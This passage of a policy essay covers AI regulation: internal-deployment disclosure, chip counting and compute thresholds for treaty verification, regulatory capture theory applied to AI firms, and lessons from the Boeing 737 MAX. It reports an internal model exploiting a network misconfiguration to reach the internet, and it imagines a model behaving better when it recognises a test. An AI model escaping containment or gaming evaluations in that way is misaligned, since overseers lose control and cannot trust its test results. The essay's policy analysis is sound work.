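Lorica recounts that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

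*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is responsible. Regulators could go further and copy another part of aviation regulation. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before a test flight, and the certificate restricts how the company may fly it. Regulators could likewise require an AI company to get permission before using a new model for its own research, and loosen the conditions as evidence accumulated.

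Some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for internal research. Lorica doubts that this would work, because public use may not reveal what happens when a model gets access to research tools. It would also expose the public to the model's risks first, which seems to conflict with the aim of protecting the public.

Checks on an open-weight model can prevent harm only before its release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove such a model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's. Testing the model with its safeguards on would therefore be a poor measure of the risk of publishing it. In early 2026 they estimated that the leading open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A regulator that checked only closed models might delay a dangerous ability by only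 a few months.

### How many chips a training run needs

Inspection depends on counting, and training a frontier model takes so much equipment that some of it should be countable. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's order and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the company needs

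2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 7,776,000 ≈ 32,000 chips.

If each chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site uses about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Heron, at 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 154,000 of these chips for the same 90 days. Faster chips would reduce both figures, so inspectors would have to record the type of chip as well as the number.

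A lower threshold means more installations to find. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) needs only about 320 of these chips for 90 days, and there are many more installations of that fairly small size than large ones.

### What inspectors could check

The simplest methods resemble a warehouse inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes counting the chips in a data centre, checking each one's unique identifier, and comparing the site's electricity use with what those chips should draw. A large difference could point to undeclared chips.

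Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same ones can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of checking, preferably without revealing company secrets:

- security features inside the chips, which could keep a record of their work;
- devices that read the data passing between chips;
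- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff; and
- national intelligence gathering.

The three methods that rely on people could begin with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The three technical methods still need research, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until that research makes substantial progress. But they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. Kozyulin's view that verification is practically impossible therefore seems too pessimistic, although a treaty signed today could not rely on unfinished equipment.

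AI inspectors would also face the problem that nuclear inspectors have with large plants. A site with a million of the chips described above can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. If inspectors could account for its operations only to within 5%, their margin of error would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶, more than enough for a run at the 10²⁶ threshold. They would need continuous monitoring to supplement the accounts, as nuclear inspectors do at a plutonium plant.

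MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls for continuous checks at declared sites. If the checks couldn't provide enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would be hard to fake but extremely expensive, because it would stop services that people use every day.

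For now, most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should start tracking chips while this is still true, even if they don't yet want to restrict training. Barnett works at MIRI, but the advice also makes sense for policies less drastic than MIRI's proposed treaty. Registering new chips would cost far less than trying to find millions of them later.

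### A threshold that keeps moving

Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful as developers learned to do more with each one. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. For an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the number of chips needed for 90 days would change as follows:

| Time from now | Threefold progress a year | Sixtyfold progress a year |
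|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| One year | 11,000 | 540 |
| Two years | 3,600 | 9 |

These estimates are too far apart to be a good basis for a treaty threshold. After two years, inspectors would still be looking for a large installation if the slower rate held, but for equipment that fits in a cupboard if the faster one did.

A fixed compute threshold would still catch the largest new training runs, because leading companies keep using more compute. It would miss models that matched an older frontier model with less compute. How much this matters depends on whether people have learned to cope with the older model's abilities. Software companies can patch the flaws that one generation of models finds, but defences against a new biological virus may take much longer to develop.

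Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, further weakens the link between compute and ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the main threats to thresholds. A model can also gain ability by using more compute each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all the existing threshold rules it surveyed counted training compute, and none imposed a duty based on the compute used to run a model. It suggests that an ability otherwise requiring 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model used more compute for each answer.

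Distributed training splits a run among several sites, which weakens the assumption that inspectors can look for one enormous building. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that governments register computing clusters above a certain size, track chips, examine company accounts and protect whistleblowers. These measures would help, but would also bring many more organisations under inspection.

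Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require limits on research into more efficient training. That is a much bigger step than counting chips, since governments would be deciding what scientists may study. A national regulator with more modest aims could lower its threshold regularly and use it only to choose which models to test.

Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink to a third every year. The IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235 is 25 kg. If it shrank at that rate, it would fall below 1 kg within three years, and inspectors would struggle to track it with the present system of seals and scales.

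Unlike uranium, an AI model can also be copied. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and no inspector can confirm that a company has deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it once it is trained. AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. They are expensive, hard to make and possible to count, but controlling them works much better before a dangerous model exists than after.

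### Where the comparisons hold

| Existing practice | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| A numerical safety target for an aircraft | No, but a regulator can require particular safeguards |
| Approval of a fixed aircraft design | Partly, if major changes trigger new tests |
| Test flights | Partly, since a failure is better evidence than a pass |
| Checks on how engineers develop an aircraft | Partly, since developers can document their choices but not fully explain the model |
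| Incident reports | Yes, if they include near misses |
| Permission to fly a prototype | Yes, as a check before internal use |
| Counting nuclear material | Yes for chips at large sites, no for copies of a model |
| Checking that declared material stays in peaceful use | Not reliably yet, because the technical methods need more research |
| A fixed quantity that signals danger | No, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |

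## What regulatory capture means, and the charge that AI companies want it

Tests of AI models leave a lot to judgement, so a regulator would often have to decide cases its rules didn't settle. Companies would have good reason to try to influence those decisions. That is one route to regulatory capture, but critics of an AI regulator use the phrase for at least three accusations: that the agency would come to favour the industry over time, that companies are asking for it to hold back competitors, and that a president would use it against companies he disliked.

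### Agencies that age, and agencies that industries acquire

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that regulatory agencies have a life cycle. It starts with a long gestation, in which public anger leads to a law, followed by an energetic youth in which inexperienced officials take on companies with better lawyers. Then the public loses interest and Congress stops paying attention. The mature agency depends on the companies for information and goodwill, and in old age it mostly protects them, even if nobody has bribed anyone.

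Bernstein drew on an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that with age it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that this famous letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission did.

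The economist George Stigler thought an agency could be captured from the start. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. If an industry gets cash from the state, new firms will arrive to share it, whereas limits on entry keep them out. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek such limits. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in one new major airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such policies because each of them loses too little to organise against them, while the few companies that gain have a strong reason to organise.

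Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks, which were taking business from the railroads by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't match, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But officials who only wanted to protect the highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the test doesn't separate the two theories as clearly as Stigler's famous sentence suggests.

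An appraisal in ProMarket, fifty years after Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation", lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. The article also found that politics often favours small firms, which its admirers tend to forget. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

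### Bootleggers, Baptists and experts

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why regulation that serves private interests often has sincere supporters. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it removed their competition for a day. The Baptists argued for the law in public, and the bootleggers could quietly supply money.

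Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs many AI start-ups, applied the comparison to AI in 2023. He called people worried about AI risk the Baptists and company heads who stood to profit from regulation the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether a law is good. Closing shops on Sunday might have reduced drunkenness whatever the bootleggers wanted. AI company heads are also hard to sort into the two groups, since the same person can fear a disaster and expect to profit from the rules against it.

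Later scholars described subtler forms of capture. In information capture, companies control what officials know by withholding facts or by sending more technical material than an agency can read. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions because they admire its leaders or belong to the same social circles.

The leaked Anthropic bill shows how easily dependence on companies for information can begin. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas written as a bill. So the company wrote one and gave it to a few congressional offices. This is ordinary practice in Washington and nobody did anything improper, but the first draft of a law often determines what everyone then argues about.

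### How to prove it

Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition because they thought scholars and journalists diagnosed capture too easily. On their account, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should:

1. say what the public interest requires, in terms definite enough for somebody to prove them wrong;
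2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and
3. show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of the move.

Suppose an AI regulator allows a model to give useful help with a biological weapon once in 1,000 attempts. After a year of meetings with the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, it raises the limit to five in 1,000. The change helps the company, but the regulator may have made it after learning that its test counted harmless answers as dangerous. The case for capture would be much stronger if the regulator's own scientists had opposed the change and the wording of the new rule had come from the company's letter.

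Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Suppose an honest agency would be worth $10 billion a year to the public after its costs. If industry influence cuts that to $4 billion, they would call the capture weak, and the public is still better off with the agency. If the industry uses the agency to shut out competitors and the public ends up losing $2 billion a year, the capture is strong, and closing or replacing the agency would be better. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. So even if companies are certain to influence an AI regulator, that alone doesn't mean Congress shouldn't create one.

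The test's weak point is its first step. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars have failed to find an objective way to identify capture, because the usual definitions depend on a judgement about what is good for the public. So two honest people can agree on every fact about an AI law and still disagree about whether companies captured it.

### The forecast that an AI agency will drift

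Hawley made the first accusation in 2023, when he said that agencies usually end up serving the interests they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect this with AI: the technology changes fast, the companies know much more than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek advice from companies that have a stake in the answer.

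The forecast can't pass Carpenter and Moss's test, because the agency doesn't exist and has no policy that could shift. It could still be right as a claim about probabilities, and the record of older regulators is better evidence for it than anything AI companies say now.

Groups outside the AI industry would also have an interest in the agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that the professions AI threatens, such as teaching, medicine and law, are at least as much of a worry. For example, lawyers might press an AI agency to require a lawyer's signature on every contract a model drafts. Carpenter and Moss accept that groups other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator. The professions would have much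 less to ask for from an agency confined to biological weapons, hacking and loss of control than from one responsible for every use of AI.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

David Sacks made the second accusation in October 2025, when he was Trump's adviser on AI. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

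Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, repeated the charge in November 2026, after Amodei's second essay on pacing. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called the plan obvious regulatory capture because it would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and said it couldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, suggested a financial motive, arguing that Anthropic needed AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing at an extraordinary rate.

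People who want a regulator can share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. That position is compatible with a public agency such as the one Ro Khanna wants, provided the companies don't design it.

Sacks meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test by naming a public interest, an open market in which small developers can compete. But he can't point to a policy shift, because Congress hasn't passed the plan. His accusation is therefore one of attempted capture, which depends on intent. The company would undoubtedly benefit from some forms of regulation, but Carpenter and Moss insist that a benefit doesn't prove a motive.

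Anthropic's draft bill is the best evidence of what the company asks for when it writes the text itself. It supports an accusation closer to what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken the rules, than to the charge that they want to keep competitors out. Hashim thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expected the bill's self-certified evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

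A law could cause both harms if it required paperwork that no small company could afford but never stopped a dangerous model. Marcus warned of roughly this in 2023. But the June framework exempts most small companies, so critics have a stronger case that Anthropic wants mild rules than that it wants rules only the largest companies can meet.

Sacks isn't neutral either. He is a venture capitalist, and he argued in September that AI safety was up to developers and that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic", as CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports. Someone who opposes regulation on other grounds has an obvious reason to accuse AI companies of seeking capture. That doesn't refute his argument, and the same is true of Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic.

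### A president and a list of enemies

The third accusation is that the government controls the companies, rather than the other way round, and uses its power to license, test or block models to reward friends and punish critics. Anthropic has been the most open about fearing this. Amodei asked in June for protections against political favouritism, and Hashim read the draft bill as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted. He quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

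This is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if a company is behind it. If the president blocks Heron because its developer criticised him, policy may well have moved away from the public interest, but no industry caused the change. If a rival had asked him to block it, the decision might meet all three steps of the test. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models doesn't clearly fit either case, because the government never published its reasons and no evidence has emerged that a competitor asked for it.

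An agency that answers closely to elected politicians is harder for an industry to gradually win over, but easier for a president to misuse. The draft bill's requirement to persuade a judge before blocking a model would restrain a conscientious regulator as well as a vindictive president.

### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the most careful study of capture in AI policy so far, is based on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts at European or British organisations. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewers showed each person a list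 of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems policymakers discuss, for instance the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or providing the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones |
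| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policy through the press |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more than they can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the work of standards bodies |

Most of the interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of the danger Sacks describes. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of these said that regulatory barriers to entry didn't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Another thought companies weren't seeking such barriers because they hadn't yet turned AI into a successful business, as they since have.

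Some suggested selfish reasons for a company to support regulation. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already did, so that they would have little to change while their competitors had to catch up. This motive is more plausible than a plot to destroy start-ups. It is also harder to detect, because the law might also be a good one.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate continues, and question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation. By contrast, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, treat capture as already happening and call the industry's control of the debate a significant threat to the rule of law.

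The table counts the interviews that raised each channel, not how much the channel changed any policy. The sample was small and came partly from personal referrals, and people at advocacy groups may notice corporate influence more readily than their own. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Fifteen interviews mentioned preventing harm, but no other goal had support in even half of the interviews, so the group would have struggled with the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test.

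### Lobbying and election money

Companies and their trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The total number of AI lobbyists had more than doubled in a year. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying. Meta spent about $26 million, though on many subjects besides AI.

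The election money is larger and supports both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over strict state ones, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state races in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards and hoped to raise at least $50 million.

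These sums are hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI industry as a whole is trying to buy itself a strict regulator. As of early 2026, the groups wary of strict rules had several times as much money as their opponents, which better fits the fear of weak regulation. Anthropic could still be seeking an advantage that other companies oppose, and it is impossible to tell from a donation alone whether the donor is worried about bioweapons or about start-ups.

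Donors' positions also change. In November 2026 Brockman and Altman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Wei and colleagues note that many companies have supported regulation much more strongly in public than in private, so their lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence of their position than an essay.

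### Who can afford a $20 million rule

Entrenchment is the protection of large firms by rules that weigh more heavily on small ones, and it can happen without anyone intending it. If a law costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million, which may be enough to keep the smaller company out of the market.

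Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of rules that hurt small firms, though he accepts that such rules may protect health or safety on balance. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs so much that established firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators. Peltzman also blames the banking reforms of 2010 for driving out many smaller banks, though the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s.

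Exempting small companies removes much of the problem. The table assumes that every company trains a model above the compute threshold in Anthropic's June framework, and that none spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Annual AI revenue | $20 million as a share | Would the framework cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | No |
| $499 million | 4% | No |
| $501 million | 4% | Yes |
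| $3 billion | 0.7% | Yes |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | Yes |

Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue removes the worst cases and leaves the heaviest burden on those just above the threshold. A company with $499 million in revenue would face $20 million a year in compliance costs if its sales rose by $2 million. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, economists have found an unusual number of firms with 49. Phasing in the duties would make the jump in costs smaller. For developers of frontier models, though, $20 million is only 2% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than the law would.

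Delay may do more harm than the direct cost. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and waits three months for approval loses $150 million before it has sold anything. A firm deadline for reviews therefore protects competition better than a discount on the fee.

Sacks's point about custom models concerns a different cost, which grows with the number of models. If testing costs $2 million a model, a large laboratory with three models would pay $6 million, while a firm that tailors 200 models for hospitals and banks would pay $400 million. Amodei's plan wouldn't normally impose this absurd expense, because most such models fall far below the compute threshold. The difficult case is when a business adapts another company's frontier model, and a law should specify which of the two has to test it.

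An exemption can still fail if customers ignore it. A hospital may prefer to buy only from developers that have passed the official tests, even if the law exempts others from testing. Something like this happened after the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and other tools. Within a week the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

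The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A study by Janssen and colleagues found longer-lasting damage among phone apps. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have had little value, but fewer new apps probably meant fewer good ones.

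The GDPR is a limited guide to the likely effects of the AI proposals, because it applied to almost every business that handled Europeans' data, with only narrow exemptions for small firms, while the proposals would cover perhaps a dozen developers. A broad AI law with weak exemptions would probably resemble the GDPR more closely.

Companies can also lobby over thresholds. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its compute threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Small companies can try to steer regulation for their own benefit too. Two interviewees independently mentioned Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

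### Open-weight developers

Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will, because those companies already employ the necessary lawyers and security teams. Besides the expense, open-weight developers can't recall a model once they have released it, so a law requiring every developer to withdraw faulty models could prevent open release even if it never mentioned it.

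The closed companies would gain from that, and Sacks's supporters would have a concrete complaint. But not every restriction on open models would be suspect. If a test before release showed that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, barring the developer from publishing its weights would serve the public, even though it would also benefit OpenAI.

A fair law would impose most of an open-weight developer's duties before release and would also have to deal with foreign models. If the rules stopped an American developer from publishing weights while businesses kept downloading similarly capable Chinese models, the law would reduce competition without making anyone much safer.

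### The antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026, despite years of feuds, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

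The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Under American law, competitors who say or do the same thing at the same time haven't broken antitrust law unless other evidence suggests that they coordinated. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned together for restrictions on trucks. Stigler later studied the same contest. Public essays calling for a regulator are therefore probably safe, but a private promise to delay the next model would not be.

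The suit is about collusion, not capture, but it draws attention to the part of the AI proposals that Stigler would have found most suspicious, a legal limit on the pace of development. Such a limit could spare the companies some of the enormous cost of competing. Who would benefit depends on the rule. A general ban on larger training runs would preserve the present leaders' advantage. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which applies only after a company has built a much stronger model, would mostly delay the leader and give its rivals a chance to catch up.

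## What happened at the aviation, nuclear and financial regulators

Nobody yet knows whether companies will capture an AI regulator, but official inquiries have examined the worst failures of the regulators that the proposals copy. Some blamed capture, while others found that officials knew too little or that the law had given them the wrong job. In several cases, more than one of these explanations is right.

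### How Boeing came to approve most of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated a design from 1967. Its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

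The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing employees in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, the agency had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing had about 1,500 employees with delegated authority.

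The FAA's own engineers are supposed to review anything new or critical. The agency at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it handed final approval to Boeing, according to a government review reported by Insurance Journal (2020). FAA engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash, when some first learned how it worked.

The House inquiry found several points at which Boeing's staff knew something important that the FAA did not.

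| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic"; federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds | Nothing, as far as the committee could tell, though four delegated employees knew |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an older system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | No sign that the delegated employee who agreed to the plan told the agency |
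| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours later did not know of the redesign |
| 2016 | A delegated employee worried that MCAS could activate repeatedly | The concern stayed inside Boeing |

Boeing disputed the committee's reading of the 2013 meeting and said its staff had decided to keep using the name MCAS. The committee accepted that no rule required Boeing to share the simulator result. In a Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

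### Captured, outmatched or deceived

The House report blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

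Capture explains less about MCAS itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process handled new technology in old designs poorly and did not give Boeing's delegated staff enough independence. In a settlement with the Justice Department that year, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only two dozen engineers and was poorly equipped to notice the deception.

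Congress, like FAA managers, wanted the agency to do less of the checking. A 2018 law, described in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. President Trump signed it less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash, too late to affect the MAX's certificate.

The FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to excuse. By December 2018 it knew about MCAS and had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

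Lack of expertise and weak disclosure rules therefore seem to be the main reasons the FAA missed the flaw, while deference to Boeing made it less likely to ask hard questions. An AI law could fix the disclosure problem fairly easily. Suppose engineers find that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, behaves better when it recognises a test. If the law requires only the results of listed tests, the company can keep quiet about this, much as Boeing did about its simulator. A duty to report any unexpected result that affects safety would prevent this, provided the regulator had staff who could understand the report.

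### The reform law and four missing bolts

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve each delegated employee itself and assign them FAA advisers, and made it illegal for a manufacturer to put undue pressure on them. The law also barred the FAA from delegating the approval of key safety features, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*. Elias notes that it repealed the 2018 provisions on speed and delegation. But the basic framework remained, because regulators around the world rely on delegation, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*.

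On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. CBS News reported that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Workers had removed the plug during a repair at the factory, and nobody had properly replaced the bolts that held it. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and found that the FAA's poor surveillance had contributed.

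DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) counted more than 300 FAA audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when agency policy required 54. But inspectors largely relied on their own experience to choose what to audit, and they usually visited during weekday day shifts. Final assembly of the 737 and the 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. At about 100 audits a year, each covering one process, checking them all would take 68 years.

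Boeing kept data on which areas and shifts at its 787 assembly plant most often had to redo work. FAA inspectors assessing the plant's risks did not ask for the data, and no rule required them to. This looks more like a poor inspection method than capture. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by running hundreds of routine tests without asking for the company's internal records of near misses, which would show where to look.

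### What Boeing has got back

In 2019 the FAA took over the final airworthiness check on every new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could resume doing all of them because the company's findings had been similar to those of government inspectors (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA had also raised its monthly limit on MAX production, imposed after the door-plug failure, from 38 aircraft to 47.

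The alternating weeks were a sensible trial because they at least produced evidence. In 2024 the inspector general had criticised the FAA for having no criteria for returning this authority to Boeing. But Boeing knew when its work was being compared, and checks on finished aircraft cannot show whether its staff would now speak up about a flaw in a new design. The FAA says its inspectors will use the time they save to look for defects earlier in production. If they do, safety could improve even though Boeing has regained authority.

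On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, after years of delay. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval triggers new safety requirements across the MAX fleet. The 2020 law would have required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner certified after 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the last two MAX versions by then, so Congress exempted them in return for these safety features, which airlines must also fit to older MAX aircraft. The trade may have been reasonable, but it shows that a company can win an exemption from the legislature that its regulator has no power to grant.

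### Flying became safer all the same

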